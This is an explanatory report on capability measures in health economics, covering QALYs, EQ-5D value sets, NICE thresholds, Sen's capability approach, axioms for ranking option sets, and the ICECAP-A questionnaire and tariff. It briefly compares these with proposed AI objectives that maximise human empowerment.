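# Capability measures in health economics compared with AI objectives that maximise human empowerment

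## Background: from health gain to freedom as the thing to be measured

Capability measures in health economics are questionnaires, each with its own scoring rule, that rate a person's life by what they are able to do and be. They grew out of the work of Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher who held that neither income nor satisfaction is a reliable guide to how well someone's life is going. The best known are the ICECAP questionnaires, which researchers in Britain developed. A few researchers in artificial intelligence have proposed a similar-sounding aim for AI systems, which is to maximise the range of outcomes or goals that people can bring about. Both groups have to turn freedom into a number and settle, openly or by default, how that number changes when someone dies early or suffers a great deal of pain. Health economists have longer experience of this, with real patients and budgets,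 so this report asks which features of their measures an AI objective could adopt and what the drawbacks would be.

### One number for health benefit

A health service cannot pay for everything that would benefit its patients. *Applying the Capability Approach in Health Economic Evaluations* (Mitchell, Roberts and colleagues, 2016) starts from the premise that people's wants are unlimited but the supply of doctors, nurses and hospitals is not. Health services therefore have to choose between treatments for different diseases. A surgeon can compare two hip implants by pain and range of movement, and a psychiatrist can compare two antidepressants on a mood scale. But a manager deciding whether to spend the next million pounds on hips or depression needs a unit of benefit that applies to both.

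One option is to measure benefit in money. In cost-benefit analysis, the usual method for roads and environmental projects, economists value each benefit by what people would pay for it. Mitchell and colleagues report that the method has remained little used in health care, partly because it puts a price on human life. It also ties benefit to purchasing power, which fits poorly with the aims of a public health service. Brouwer, Culyer and colleagues (2008), in *Welfarism vs. extra-welfarism*, cite the 1944 British white paper on a national health service, in which the government promised the best available care to everyone, whether or not they could pay.

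Most health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, instead. It dates from 1977 and has changed little since. An analyst multiplies a length of time in years by a health weight, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is a state neither better nor worse than being dead. This allows analysts to compare treatments that improve health with treatments that extend life. A treatment that raises someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.75 for four years yields one QALY (0.25 × 4), and so does one that gives a dying patient two more years at a weight of 0.5 (0.5 × 2).

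The weights depend on patients, who describe their health, and on members of the general public, who say how good or bad the described states are. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, prefers that patients describe their health using a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D. The questionnaire covers five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities such as work or housework, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In each area the patient picks one level, from "no problems" to the most severe. The older version has three levels per area, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible health states, and the newer EQ-5D-5L has five, which gives 3,125.

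Researchers mostly value the states with the time trade-off. An interviewer asks a respondent to compare living in a given state for, say, ten years and then dying with living a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the respondent finds the two equally good. If the respondent is indifferent between ten years in the state and five years in full health, the state receives a weight of 5/10 = 0.5. Some states receive weights below zero. NICE requires a task like this, in which people have to choose. Mitchell and colleagues note that NICE rules out rating states from 0 to 100 because a rating requires no sacrifice.

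No study can ask the public about thousands of health states one by one, so Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, ran interviews on 102 of them. They interviewed 1,200 adults from all four UK nations, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary of the research. A statistical model then supplies values for the remaining states. The result is a value set, or tariff, which is a table that turns any pattern of answers into one weight.

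These tables can go out of date, and NICE argued in its consultation that its existing values, which came from interviews in the early 1990s, probably no longer match what people in Britain care about. NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new set, as Lamb (2026) reports for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*. Lamb expects treatments that lengthen life to look better value under the new table and treatments that only improve its quality to look worse. This would happen if the new weights for poor health are higher than the old ones, because an extra year in poor health would then count for more and lifting somebody out of it would count for less.

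With QALYs in hand, NICE's committees can compare a new treatment with the care that patients already get. They divide the extra cost by the extra benefit:

cost per QALY gained = (cost of new treatment − cost of present care) ÷ (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with present care)

A drug that costs £12,000 more per patient than current care and adds 0.4 QALY costs £30,000 per QALY gained. For more than two decades NICE compared such figures with a range of £20,000 to £30,000, which put this drug at the upper limit. The government has since decided to raise the range, and it is now £25,000 to £35,000, which puts the drug in the middle. NICE applies this range to technology appraisals, its assessments of medicines and other new health technologies. Treatments for ultra-rare diseases have a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains how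 committees used the old range. A medicine had to cost less than £20,000 per QALY gained to be recommended for routine use. Between £20,000 and £30,000, committees also considered how uncertain the evidence was and how innovative the drug was. Above £30,000, they did not regard it as cost-effective.

Mitchell and colleagues cite an estimate that the old £30,000 ceiling alone predicts 82 per cent of NICE's decisions. They also report that some health economists thought even the old range too generous and proposed £13,000. The threshold is supposed to represent what the same money would achieve elsewhere in the health service. If £13,000 buys a QALY there, then when a drug is approved at £30,000 per QALY, other patients lose more than two QALYs for each one the drug provides. The government instead favoured a more generous threshold, and regulations in force since 24 March 2026 give ministers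 a limited power to set the standard threshold themselves, according to the UK government (2026). Many economists would object both to taking the weights from a sample of the public and to letting politicians set the price of a QALY, for reasons that go back to an older dispute about what may count as a benefit.

### Welfarism, and what health economists added to it

Brouwer and colleagues trace standard welfare economics to four assumptions: that individuals rank their options and choose the one they prefer; that they are the best judges of what adds to their utility; that only outcomes matter, not the processes or intentions that led to them; and that the goodness of a social state depends only on the utilities of the individuals in it. Strictly, welfarism is only the last of these. "Utility" here is a number that represents a person's order of preference. It need not mean pleasure, and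 the preferences need not be selfish.

Many welfarists add that nobody can compare one person's utility with another's. That leaves them with the Pareto principle, under which social welfare clearly rises only when somebody gains and nobody loses. Sen thought this principle was far from enough for judging social welfare. An economy can satisfy it and still be "perfectly disgusting", as he put it, with some people in misery and others in luxury, if nobody can help the miserable without taking something from the rich.

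Sen's deeper objection was that economists who look only at utility attend to people's mental reactions to their circumstances and miss what those circumstances enable them to do and be. The two can differ because people adapt. Brouwer and colleagues quote the philosopher G. A. Cohen on the person who has learned to smile in the face of adversity and who should not lose a claim to compensation on that account. Suppose a woman loses the use of her legs and after some years reports that she is as content as before. If only contentment counts, coping well weakens her case for a wheelchair. A welfarist can answer that she would surely still prefer to walk, and that utility in the sense of preference reflects this. But people also stop wanting what they have long been unable to have, and welfarists do not usually ask how a preference came about.

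The health economist Anthony Culyer took up Sen's criticism and gave the alternative the name it has in health economics, extra-welfarism. He wanted social judgements to consider both people's utilities and their characteristics, such as whether they are happy, out of pain, free to choose, physically mobile and honest.

Brouwer, Culyer and colleagues later set out four differences between the schools. The basic one is which outcomes count. Welfarists count only individual utility, whereas extra-welfarists may also count health, patient satisfaction or the burden on family carers, regardless of their effect on utility. The second difference is who values the outcomes. Welfarists normally rely on the person affected, but extra-welfarists may turn to experts, a decision-maker with authority or a sample of the public. The EQ-5D weights are an example, since the people interviewed value states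 that they may never enter. The third difference is weighting for fairness. Extra-welfarists may give more weight to a QALY that goes to someone in very poor health, or to someone too young to have had what the economist Alan Williams called a "fair innings", and they may do so on grounds of need or desert rather than anyone's preferences. The fourth difference is how people are compared. It may be impossible to know whether a sick person has less utility than a healthy one, but the sick person certainly has less health, and extra-welfarists are content to compare people on that basis.

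All this requires an authority to pick the outcomes and the weights, and Brouwer and colleagues concede that this may make extra-welfarism inherently paternalistic. They see no way to avoid this. Restricting the account to utility is also a choice that somebody makes for other people.

Extra-welfarists may in theory count almost anything, but in practice they have counted health. Mitchell and colleagues, drawing on the economist Jeremiah Hurley, complain that health economists kept the welfarist procedure of judging by consequences and maximising a total, and merely replaced utility with health. Brouwer and colleagues reply that this mistakes one application for the whole approach. They argue that extra-welfarists working on schools or prisons would count other things, and that money spent on health care could have bought more than health. This is a fair account of the theory, but the complaint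 was about practice. NICE does depart somewhat from plain maximisation. It accepts higher prices for treatments of the most severe diseases, and can do so where health inequalities are large. Extra-welfarists allow weights of this kind, but the benefit NICE weights is still health.

Birch and Donaldson (2003), in *Valuing the benefits and costs of health care programmes*, doubt that extra-welfarism adds anything "extra". They argue that the faults critics find in welfarism lie in how economists have applied it, and that the framework itself can accommodate everything extra-welfarists care about. They add that the methods behind the QALY share their theoretical roots with willingness to pay, which in their view handles the difficulties common to both better. Their case for shared roots is strong, because the time trade-off also elicits preferences, with respondents stating how many years of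 life they would give up for better health. Brouwer and colleagues accept that preferences can supply the QALY weights but deny that the resulting numbers are utilities in the usual sense, because they come from people other than the patients and because analysts use them to compare one patient with another. The choice between money and years also matters, because a rich person can offer far more money than a poor person for the same operation, while both have the same ten years to trade in a time trade-off interview.

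The claim that welfarism has room for everything is weaker for freedom. A welfarist can count freedom only as far as the people concerned prefer to have it, but Sen was worried about people who have stopped hoping for it.

### Functioning and capability

Sen's alternative covered more than health. He distinguished functionings from capabilities. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as seeing friends or being nourished. A capability is a person's real freedom to achieve a functioning, whether or not they use it. A person's capability set contains all the combinations of functionings open to them, and the life they lead is one choice from that set.

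His standard illustration contrasts fasting with starving. Two people have eaten nothing for a week. One is fasting for religious reasons and has a full larder, while the other has no food available. A doctor who examined them might find no difference, because their functioning is the same as far as nourishment goes. Their satisfaction may not differ either, if the starving person has become resigned. But being well nourished is in the capability set of only the person who is fasting, who has chosen not to take up that option. Unused options like this make capability hard to measure, because an observer can see what people do but has to find out in some other way what they could have done.

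Researchers disagree about whether the QALY already captures some of this. Mitchell and colleagues mention Richard Cookson, and more recently Han Bleichrodt and John Quiggin, as economists who have argued for reading QALYs as a measure of capability. But Mitchell and colleagues' own review of attempts to measure capability in health research found no study that relied on health status alone. They also list areas of care in which researchers have asked for something broader, including social care, palliative care and chronic pain. In social care, for example, a home help may enable an old man to visit his friends again without changing his mobility or pain. Sen never fixed a list of the capabilities that matter or a rule for what to do with them. Mitchell and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since researchers can adapt the approach to the policy in question, but also as an obstacle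 to using it in place of the QALY.

Research on AI has developed a similar idea. Earlier work measured an agent's "empowerment" by how much information its actions can carry into later states of its surroundings, and some researchers explored having AI systems maximise this quantity for a human user. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this measure has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. They propose one, inspired by Sen's capability approach, that depends on how many possible goals a person can attain and how reliably. Their AI system would neither know nor guess what anyone actually wants, on the grounds that human goals change and observers cannot identify them with certainty. They also remark that a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult to compile. Their working hypothesis is that such a goal-agnostic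 AI can be both useful and safe. Their measure gives no possible goal extra weight for being worth attaining, whereas health services base QALYs on what members of the public say about how bad each health state is.

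## Valuing a set of options: counting them or judging how good they are

A capability set is a collection of possible lives, so an analyst cannot enter it into a cost per QALY calculation. To compare how two treatments affect people's capabilities, the analyst needs a rule for deciding when one set is better than another, and preferably by how much. Sen left this problem open, and the economists who took it up have mostly looked for answers between two simple ones, counting the options in a set and judging the set only by its best option.

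*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) illustrates the problem with Jill, a new graduate who would most like to be a civil engineer. In one society engineering is the only occupation open to her, while in another she could also teach, nurse or practise law. She becomes an engineer in both. Whether she is any better off in the second society depends on the value of the three occupations she does not choose.

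### Counting the options

The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three axioms, which are conditions that a ranking of sets by freedom should meet. A R B means that set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, A P B means that it offers strictly more, and A I B means that they offer the same amount. |A| is the number of options in A. The axiom names below are Foster's.

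- Simple anonymity: a person with only one option has no choice, whatever the option is, so all one-option sets offer the same freedom. In symbols, {x} I {y} for any x and y.
- Simple strict monotonicity: two options offer more freedom than either of them alone. In symbols, {x, y} P {x} whenever x and y differ.
- Simple independence: adding the same new option to two sets, or taking a shared option away from both, leaves their ranking as it was. In symbols, A R B if and only if (A ∪ {z}) R (B ∪ {z}), where z is in neither A nor B.

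The theorem is that only one transitive ranking meets all three conditions:

A R B if and only if |A| ≥ |B|

Jill's occupations show why. By anonymity, {engineering} ties with {law}. Adding teaching to both preserves the tie, by independence, so {engineering, teaching} ties with {law, teaching}. Similarly, {teaching} ties with {nursing}, and adding law to both means that {law, teaching} ties with {law, nursing}. So {engineering, teaching} ties with {law, nursing}, although the two sets have no occupation in common. Repeating these steps gives a tie between any two sets of equal size.

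Monotonicity ranks {engineering, teaching} above {engineering}. Independence preserves that ranking when law is added to both sets, so a third option adds freedom just as a second did. A set of five therefore ranks above any set of four, because four of its options already tie with the smaller set and the fifth adds freedom. The proof also shows that every pair of sets can be compared, which the axioms do not assume.

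Pattanaik and Xu call their axioms plausible but call the result the "naive principle of simply counting the number of available options". Anyone who dislikes counting has to give up at least one of the axioms. Foster weakens them in turn and finds which one matters most.

Strict monotonicity matters little. If we require only that an extra option never reduces freedom, one other ranking becomes possible, a useless one in which every set offers the same freedom. Independence is more doubtful. Suppose Jill has more freedom with set A than with set B, and both sets then gain an occupation so attractive that she would never consider the others. It would be reasonable to think the two sets are now equal, but independence rules this out. Foster's weaker version requires only that a set offering at least as much freedom as another still does so after both gain the same option. The possible rankings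 still ignore the quality of the options. They count options up to some number k and ignore any more, so if k = 3, a fourth occupation gives Jill no extra freedom.

Foster identifies anonymity as the key axiom. The idea behind it is sound, since a prisoner in a comfortable cell has no more choice than a prisoner in a squalid one. But that idea concerns people with no choice at all, and the independence axiom extends it to people with many options. Foster accepts that counting options is about the best anyone can do when nothing distinguishes them. Usually, though, information about people's preferences is available, and he thinks defenders of anonymity should explain why a measure of freedom should ignore those preferences.

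Sen's best-known objection relies on the same point. Counting assigns equal freedom to a set of three options that are great, terrific and wonderful and a set of three that are bad, awful and dismal. Adding a fourth dreadful option to the second set would rank it above the first. A defender might answer that the number of options measures how much freedom people have, not how much good it does them. Sen himself had separated the extent of freedom from its importance to a person's well-being in *Freedom of Choice* (1987), a lecture he gave three years before the theorem appeared. This answer protects the theorem from the objection but makes it of little use to a health service, which has to know what a set is worth. The answer also fits badly with Sen's idea of capability, the freedom to achieve things that people value and have reason to value.

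Bleichrodt and Quiggin (2011), in *Capabilities as Menus*, point out that counting also ignores how different the options are, so twenty brands of the same painkiller count as twenty options. They add that it leaves out the psychological burden of choosing. The economist Walter Bossert, whom Foster cites, observed that the theorem also assumes people fully control what they choose. For example, a confused patient with a key to the medicine cupboard has more options than one without, but may well be worse off.

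### Letting quality in

The simplest fix is to drop anonymity, give each option a weight for its quality, and add up the weights. If each good option weighs 10 and each dreadful one weighs 1, Sen's set of three good options scores 30 and his set of three dreadful ones scores 3. But thirty-one dreadful options would still outscore the three good ones, and the total would still count twenty brands of painkiller as twenty separate options.

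Sen's own proposal, from 1991, avoids adding up. Set A offers at least as much freedom as set B if every option in B can be paired with a different option in A that is at least as good. The three good options pass this test against the three dreadful ones. A needs at least as many options as B for the pairing to work, so the number of options still matters. The rule often cannot rank two sets. For example, it cannot rank one wonderful option against two awful ones, because the second awful option has no partner. Foster reports that with five options in strict order of preference, about 15 per cent of comparisons between sets produce no ranking.

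Others have tried to measure a set's diversity by counting the distinct characteristics it offers or by measuring how much its options differ. Bleichrodt and Quiggin consider these attempts only partly successful. One difficulty is that someone must decide which differences matter. Most people would agree that the twenty painkillers amount to roughly one option, but whether nursing is closer to teaching than to law depends on what one wants from a job.

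### Judging a set by its best option

Economists have traditionally taken the opposite course and valued a set by the best thing in it:

V(A) = the highest u(x) among the options x in A

where u(x) is the utility of option x to the person choosing. Economists call this indirect utility. They apply it to a shopper's budget, for instance, which they value by the best basket of goods that it can buy. Foster shows that this rule, too, follows from a short list of axioms. In place of anonymity, it needs one-option sets to rank in the same order as the options themselves. It also needs a condition that counting violates, under which a set at least as good as each of two others is at least as good as the two combined. By counting, a set of three beats each of two separate pairs but loses to the four options together.

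The rationale for the rule is that a person can live only one life, so what matters is how good that life can be. Under the rule, Sen's dreadful options also add nothing to a set that already contains a better one. But the rule assumes that the person knows the options and makes the choice. If an enemy chose for Jill, it would make sense to value her set by its worst option, and adding an option could lower its value but never raise it.

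The rule does not capture the difference between Jill's two societies. She would choose engineering in either, so under this rule she loses nothing when the other occupations close to her. Sen makes the point with a consumer's budget. If every basket except the chosen one became unavailable, standard theory would treat the consumer as just as well off as before. He thinks this is wrong if choice has any value of its own, and one reason he gives is that choosing may itself be an important functioning.

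Sen suggests that we can keep valuing the chosen option without this loss if we describe it more fully. Choosing x from a large set S (written x/S) is a different achievement from choosing x from a smaller set T (written x/T). He calls achievements described this way "refined functionings". Fasting is one example. If a fasting person runs out of food, they eat no less than before, but they are no longer fasting because they can't choose to go without food, and they have lost something.

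This can conflict with a standard condition of rational choice, which requires anyone who picks x from a large set to pick x from any subset that contains x. Sen gives the example of a man who prefers *The Times* to other newspapers but might well choose another paper if the government forbade him to read anything but *The Times*. His behaviour is easy to understand, but it is inconsistent under the standard condition.

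### Allowing for what people might want

If Jill's preferences are fixed and known, it is still hard to explain why her unused options are worth anything, unless choosing has value in itself. Foster thinks uncertainty could also explain their value, because people often don't know what they will want. His example is Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films. On some evenings she wants dancing and dislikes fights, and on others the reverse. A musical scores 5 for her on a dance evening and −5 on a fight evening. An action film scores −3 on a dance evening and 3 on a fight evening, and a balanced film scores 0 on both.

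The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose approach Foster describes, would value a set by taking the value of its best option under each possible preference and averaging these values, weighted by how likely each preference is. If Kamala's two moods are equally likely, the musical alone is worth (5 − 5) ÷ 2 = 0. Each of the other films alone is also worth 0. The musical and the balanced film together are worth (5 + 0) ÷ 2 = 2.5, while the musical and the action film are worth (5 + 3) ÷ 2 = 4. Adding the balanced film to the musical and the action film leaves the value at 4, because Kamala would never pick it in either mood. Variety is valuable here only when the options suit different preferences. If Kamala had to book before she knew her mood, however, the balanced film might be worth having as the safe choice.

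Foster's own rule, which he calls effective freedom, does without probabilities. One set offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person might have. The price is that some pairs of sets cannot be ranked. The rules give different answers to three simple comparisons:

| Which set offers more? | Counting | Best option | Sen's pairing rule | Effective freedom |
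|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three good options or three dreadful ones | Equal | Good | Good | Good |
| One good option or three dreadful ones | Dreadful | Good | No verdict | Good |
| Engineering alone, or engineering with three jobs Jill now likes less | The larger set | Equal | The larger set | The larger set if she might come to prefer one of the other jobs, otherwise equal |

Effective freedom also implies that counting options is a fallback for an evaluator who has no idea what the person might want. If a person has only one possible preference, the rule is the same as judging a set by its best option. If every logically possible preference is allowed, including a preference for the awful over the wonderful, one set ranks above another only when it contains everything in the other and something more. Foster shows that settling the remaining comparisons by counting then gives Pattanaik and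 Xu's ranking. Heitzig and Potham's goal-agnostic AI and an AI that maximises channel-capacity empowerment both start, by design, with little idea of what people want, whereas health services can ask them.

Between these extremes, somebody has to decide which preferences to allow. The economists Jones and Sugden proposed in 1982 to include those that a reasonable person might have, even if the person choosing does not have them. The philosopher Gustafsson, in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, starts from the similar claim that if choice is valuable for its own sake, a set offers some of that value whenever rational people may differ over which of its options they most prefer. On this view Jill's other occupations count, because sensible people become teachers and lawyers, while Sen's awful option adds nothing to his wonderful one. But judging which preferences are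 reasonable invites the charge of paternalism that extra-welfarists already face.

### Cookson's reinterpretation of the QALY

In *QALYs and the capability approach*, Cookson (2005) thought that nobody could yet estimate and value capability sets directly. Asking people what they would pay was feasible, but he distrusted the answers because people's preferences adapt to their circumstances and are partly constructed as they go along. He proposed keeping the QALY but interpreting it as an index of the value of a person's capability set. The index would be cardinal, so that a rise from 0.5 to 0.75 is half as large as a rise from 0.25 to 0.75, and a given value would mean the same for everyone.

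The QALY arithmetic stays the same, but a weight of 0.6 now means that the lives open to someone with certain health problems are together worth 0.6 times as much as those open to someone in full health. Cookson defends this interpretation by arguing that health questionnaires already describe functionings and that the QALY does not commit anyone to the view that value consists in choice, satisfied desire or happiness.

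In practice this is a compromise, because the weights still come largely from choices that members of the public make in time trade-off interviews. An analyst who follows Cookson can treat those choices as evidence of a capability set's value without holding that the choices create that value. The analyst then has grounds for correcting a weight when there is reason to doubt the evidence, for example if respondents underrate life in a wheelchair because they have never tried it. But Cookson's objection to willingness to pay still applies in part, since people may also construct their answers in time trade-off interviews.

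The EQ-5D describes a person's current state, so it also leaves out the unused options that a capability set includes. In much of health care the difference is probably small, because few people choose to be in pain when they could avoid it. Sen similarly argues that life expectancy, though strictly an achievement, is closely related to the freedom to live long, since people typically take the chance of a longer life. The difference is larger for pursuits such as work and family activities, which people give up for many reasons besides illness.

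Cookson concedes that the link between QALYs and capabilities is not straightforward. He argues that his reading accounts for how the value of health depends on the rest of a person's life; being able to walk, for example, matters more to somebody who has places to go. He would modify the QALY to capture how the care process affects comfort and dignity, or how much different groups value the same state of health.

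### Bleichrodt and Quiggin's menus

Bleichrodt and Quiggin tried to derive the QALY from a theory of how to value capability sets. They treat a capability set as a menu of possible functionings, from which a person chooses later, once her preferences are clear. A representative individual with a given starting level of health and wealth ranks the menus before she knows what she will prefer. Bleichrodt and Quiggin compare her position to that of people behind the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, who choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it.

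They assume that she can rank all menus consistently, and they take two further conditions from the economist David Kreps. One is monotonicity, under which a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. The other, which they call irrelevance, is that if adding menu y to menu x makes no difference, adding y still makes no difference after x has grown. If three dreadful jobs add nothing to Jill's present four, they add nothing when she has five. Kreps showed in 1979 that any ranking of a finite range of options that meets these conditions can be written as

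V(x) = Σₛ max U*ₛ*(f), taking the maximum over all f in x

Here f is a combination of functionings, each s is a set of preferences the person might turn out to have, and U*ₛ* is her utility if she has them. Like the one for Kamala's films, the calculation takes the best option under each possible set of preferences and adds up their values. Bleichrodt and Quiggin give the example of a 20-year-old who cannot be sure how much he will value health relative to income when he is 50. They would also include reasonable preferences that the person never expects to act on. For example, someone with no wish to visit Antarctica may still object to a law against going there.

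The formula deals with Sen's objection to counting, because an option that is never best under any preference adds nothing. It handles Jill's case less well. If the sum includes only her actual preferences, and these are certain, it equals the value of her best option, and the other three occupations add nothing. Bleichrodt and Quiggin say that their model gives freedom intrinsic value, but for someone like Jill it does so only if the analyst includes preferences she does not have. Monotonicity also rules out harm from too much choice, a possibility they had criticised counting for ignoring.

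To get from menus to QALYs, they assume that a person's menu depends on her health q, which has several dimensions including length of life, and on her wealth w after paying for health care. Better health and greater wealth enlarge the menu. Some technical conditions ensure that a best choice exists, and the utilities must be smooth enough for the value of the menu to change gradually as health and wealth change. Near a given starting point, this value is then approximately a weighted sum of the changes. If the scale is set so that an extra year of life is worth 1, a small improvement in health has the value

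dQ = V₁dq₁ + V₂dq₂ + … + V*ₙ*dq*ₙ*

where dq₂, for example, is the change in mobility and V₂ is the number of extra years of life that a unit of mobility is worth. Suppose a unit of mobility is worth 0.3 of a year. A treatment that adds one unit of mobility and half a year of life then yields 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 QALY. The same method gives a price. If the person would pay €30,000 for a QALY, a figure that Bleichrodt and Quiggin consider typical, the treatment is worth €24,000 to her.

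They emphasise that the result is local, covering only small changes from a given starting point and comparisons between people with similar health and wealth. For people in very different positions, the QALY again needs the strict conditions that made it hard to justify under welfarism. The measure also takes the person's present health as its reference point, whereas the usual QALY takes full health. They see this as an improvement, because even with excellent care a 70-year-old does not have the capabilities of a healthy 25-year-old.

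The model shows that someone who believes in capability can use QALYs for small changes, but it gives no reason to prefer QALYs. Any smooth way of valuing health and wealth has local exchange rates of this kind, whether or not it involves capability. Many treatments also make large changes. A new hip that lets a housebound woman leave home may give her access to shops, friends and work all at once.

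A more basic reply is that health is too narrow a stand-in for capability. Bleichrodt and Quiggin count work, going for walks, and taking part in family and social life as functionings, but in their model only health and wealth determine which functionings a person can achieve. Two wheelchair users with the same health and income have different capability sets if one lives in a building with a lift and the other lives on the third floor of a building without one. The model assigns them the same set. Differences in how people turn resources into functionings were among Sen's main reasons for looking beyond income, but Bleichrodt and Quiggin leave them for later work.

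For the same reason, the model leaves out much of the benefit of a home help, which comes through neither the client's health nor their wealth. The alternative is to ask people directly what they are able to do and assign values to their answers, as researchers do with the ICECAP questionnaires and their tariffs.

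## The ICECAP questionnaires: how they are built, scored and tested

ICECAP-A (ICEpop CAPability measure for Adults) is a one-page questionnaire with five questions about what a person is able to have, do and feel. None of the questions mentions health or income, but the two wheelchair users who had identical capability sets in Bleichrodt and Quiggin's model would probably answer them differently, because the one on the third floor without a lift can report being less independent than the one with a lift. Researchers can use the questionnaire free of charge if they register, according to the University of Bristol's *ICECAP-A* page.

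### From interviews to five questions

To develop the questions, Al-Janabi, Flynn and Coast (2011) asked members of the public what mattered in their lives, as they describe in *Development of a self-report measure of capability wellbeing for adults*. They did this instead of starting from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities because Sen had wanted such lists to come out of deliberation.

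In 2009 they interviewed 36 adults from four areas of England, ranging from a deprived inner city to an affluent suburb. Each interview began with plain facts about family, work and health. The interviewer then asked what the person liked and disliked about their life, and why. The reasons were important because a job or a marriage can affect many parts of a life, and the researchers wanted to know what people got from it. As they worked through the transcripts they replaced categories such as "work" with more general ones such as "stress", and they ended with five attributes:

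- Stability is being able to feel settled and secure. A woman of 78 had to give up work when her health broke down, and had lived with uncertainty since.
- Attachment is being able to have love, friendship and support. A man of 62 liked having friends around "in case they're needed", though he was not sure he would ask them for help.
- Autonomy is being able to be independent, which includes privacy and making one's own decisions. For a man of 86, the worst humiliation was being told to stop doing something.
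- Achievement is being able to make progress and have others notice it. A physics teacher of 28 who had gone six years without promotion felt "left on the shelf".
- Enjoyment is being able to have pleasure, whether quiet or exciting. A man of 75 was miserable for a week or two when a chest infection kept him indoors.

The 62-year-old values being able to call on his friends even if he never does, so they are like the fasting person's full larder.

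Several people cared about the kind of world they lived in, and one woman was troubled that prisoners at Guantanamo had not had a trial. Al-Janabi and colleagues excluded this concern because a new drug or surgical device would not affect it, and because it might matter so much to people that their answers could not be valued statistically. The first reason suits a measure for health and social care, but the second has more to do with the method than with what people value.

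ICECAP-A has no health attribute because the researchers treated health as an influence on its five attributes, along with money, crime and family. They argue that the EQ-5D may count a health problem twice, once as pain and again as difficulty with usual activities. In ICECAP-A, a painful knee affects the score only if it reduces an attribute such as independence or enjoyment.

The researchers went back to 18 of the 36 participants to find everyday wording. "Stability" made people think of mental instability, so the questionnaire uses "settled and secure" instead. "Affection" struck people as trivial. When "support" came first in the question on attachment, people thought of charity and state help, so the wording became "love, friendship and support".

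Each question has four possible answers, from no capability (level 1) to full capability (level 4). The top answer on stability is "I am able to feel settled and secure in all areas of my life". The next two answers replace "all" with "many" and "a few", and the last is being unable to feel settled and secure in any area. The questions on achievement and independence follow a similar pattern. Love and enjoyment have no obvious maximum. The researchers considered "all that I want" for the top answer but decided it would measure preferences, so they used "a lot".

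### Best-worst scaling

A person's answers form a five-digit profile, such as 21231, in the order stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. A tariff turns each of the 4⁵ = 1,024 possible profiles into a number. In *Scoring the ICECAP*, Flynn, Huynh and colleagues (2013) estimated the UK tariff from interviews with 413 adults at randomly selected addresses in Great Britain.

They used best-worst scaling, in which an interviewer shows the respondent a profile of an imaginary life and asks which of its five features is best and which is worst. The life might combine complete independence and a lot of enjoyment with little achievement, little security and no love, friendship or support. A respondent might choose independence as the best feature and the lack of love as the worst. Respondents never have to compare whole lives with each other, a task that had proved more demanding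 and produced more data that was useless in earlier work on the questionnaire for older people.

Each respondent judged 16 profiles, in which every level of every attribute appeared four times. Half the respondents received a mirror-image set. The researchers tried to avoid profiles with an obvious answer, such as those with one attribute at its highest level and the other four at their lowest.

The statistical model assumes that people usually choose the feature they value most but sometimes make errors. If v₁ to v₅ are the values of the five features on show, the probability that a respondent picks feature i as the best is

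P(i is best) = exp(vᵢ) ÷ [exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + … + exp(v₅)]

People should therefore pick a feature as best about 2.7 times as often as one worth one unit less. For the worst feature, the signs are reversed, so picking the worst from features worth 2, 4, 7 and 8 is equivalent to picking the best from −2, −4, −7 and −8. The tariff starts from the values that best fit everyone's choices.

Some people choose more consistently than others. Someone who answers almost at random will appear to care little about anything, even if their real preferences are ordinary. Flynn and colleagues therefore estimated consistency separately from preference. They found two groups with different preferences. The 216 people in one group valued attachment most, and the 197 in the other valued stability most, with autonomy a close second. They averaged the two groups' values and rescaled them so that 11111, no capability,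 scores 0 and 44444, full capability, scores 1. On the QALY scale, by contrast, 0 means being dead.

| Attribute | Level 1 (none) | Level 2 (a little, a few) | Level 3 (quite a lot, many) | Level 4 (a lot, all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | −0.0008 | 0.1013 | 0.1915 | 0.2221 |
| Attachment | −0.0239 | 0.0964 | 0.1890 | 0.2276 |
| Autonomy | 0.0063 | 0.0836 | 0.1560 | 0.1881 |
| Achievement | 0.0210 | 0.0909 | 0.1588 | 0.1811 |
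| Enjoyment | −0.0026 | 0.0693 | 0.1540 | 0.1811 |

A person's score is the sum of five entries, one from each row. Flynn and colleagues give the example of someone who moves from 21231 to 43342:

before: 0.1013 − 0.0239 + 0.0836 + 0.1588 − 0.0026 = 0.3172

after: 0.2221 + 0.1890 + 0.1560 + 0.1811 + 0.0693 = 0.8175

The gain is 0.5003. If it lasts for a year, it is worth about half a year of full capability, which analysts calculate by multiplying years of life by an ICECAP score. The negative entries in the first column have no special meaning, because the rescaling fixed only the total for each profile. The five entries in that column add up to zero, the lowest score a profile can have.

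### What the tariff rewards

Steps near the bottom of the scale are worth more than steps near the top. Raising all five attributes from level 1 to level 2 adds 0.44 to the score, raising them from 2 to 3 adds 0.41, and raising them from 3 to 4 adds only 0.15. A person who goes from no love, friendship and support to a little gains 0.120, about three times as much as someone who goes from quite a lot to a lot (0.039). Enjoyment is a slight exception, because its middle step is the largest. Someone adding up scores across patients would therefore somewhat favour those with the least capability, even without an extra weight for fairness.

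The wording may explain part of this, since "quite a lot" and "a lot" are close in meaning. But the last step is also small for stability, where the wording changes from "many areas" to "all areas". The respondents therefore probably cared more about avoiding a very poor life than about perfecting a good one.

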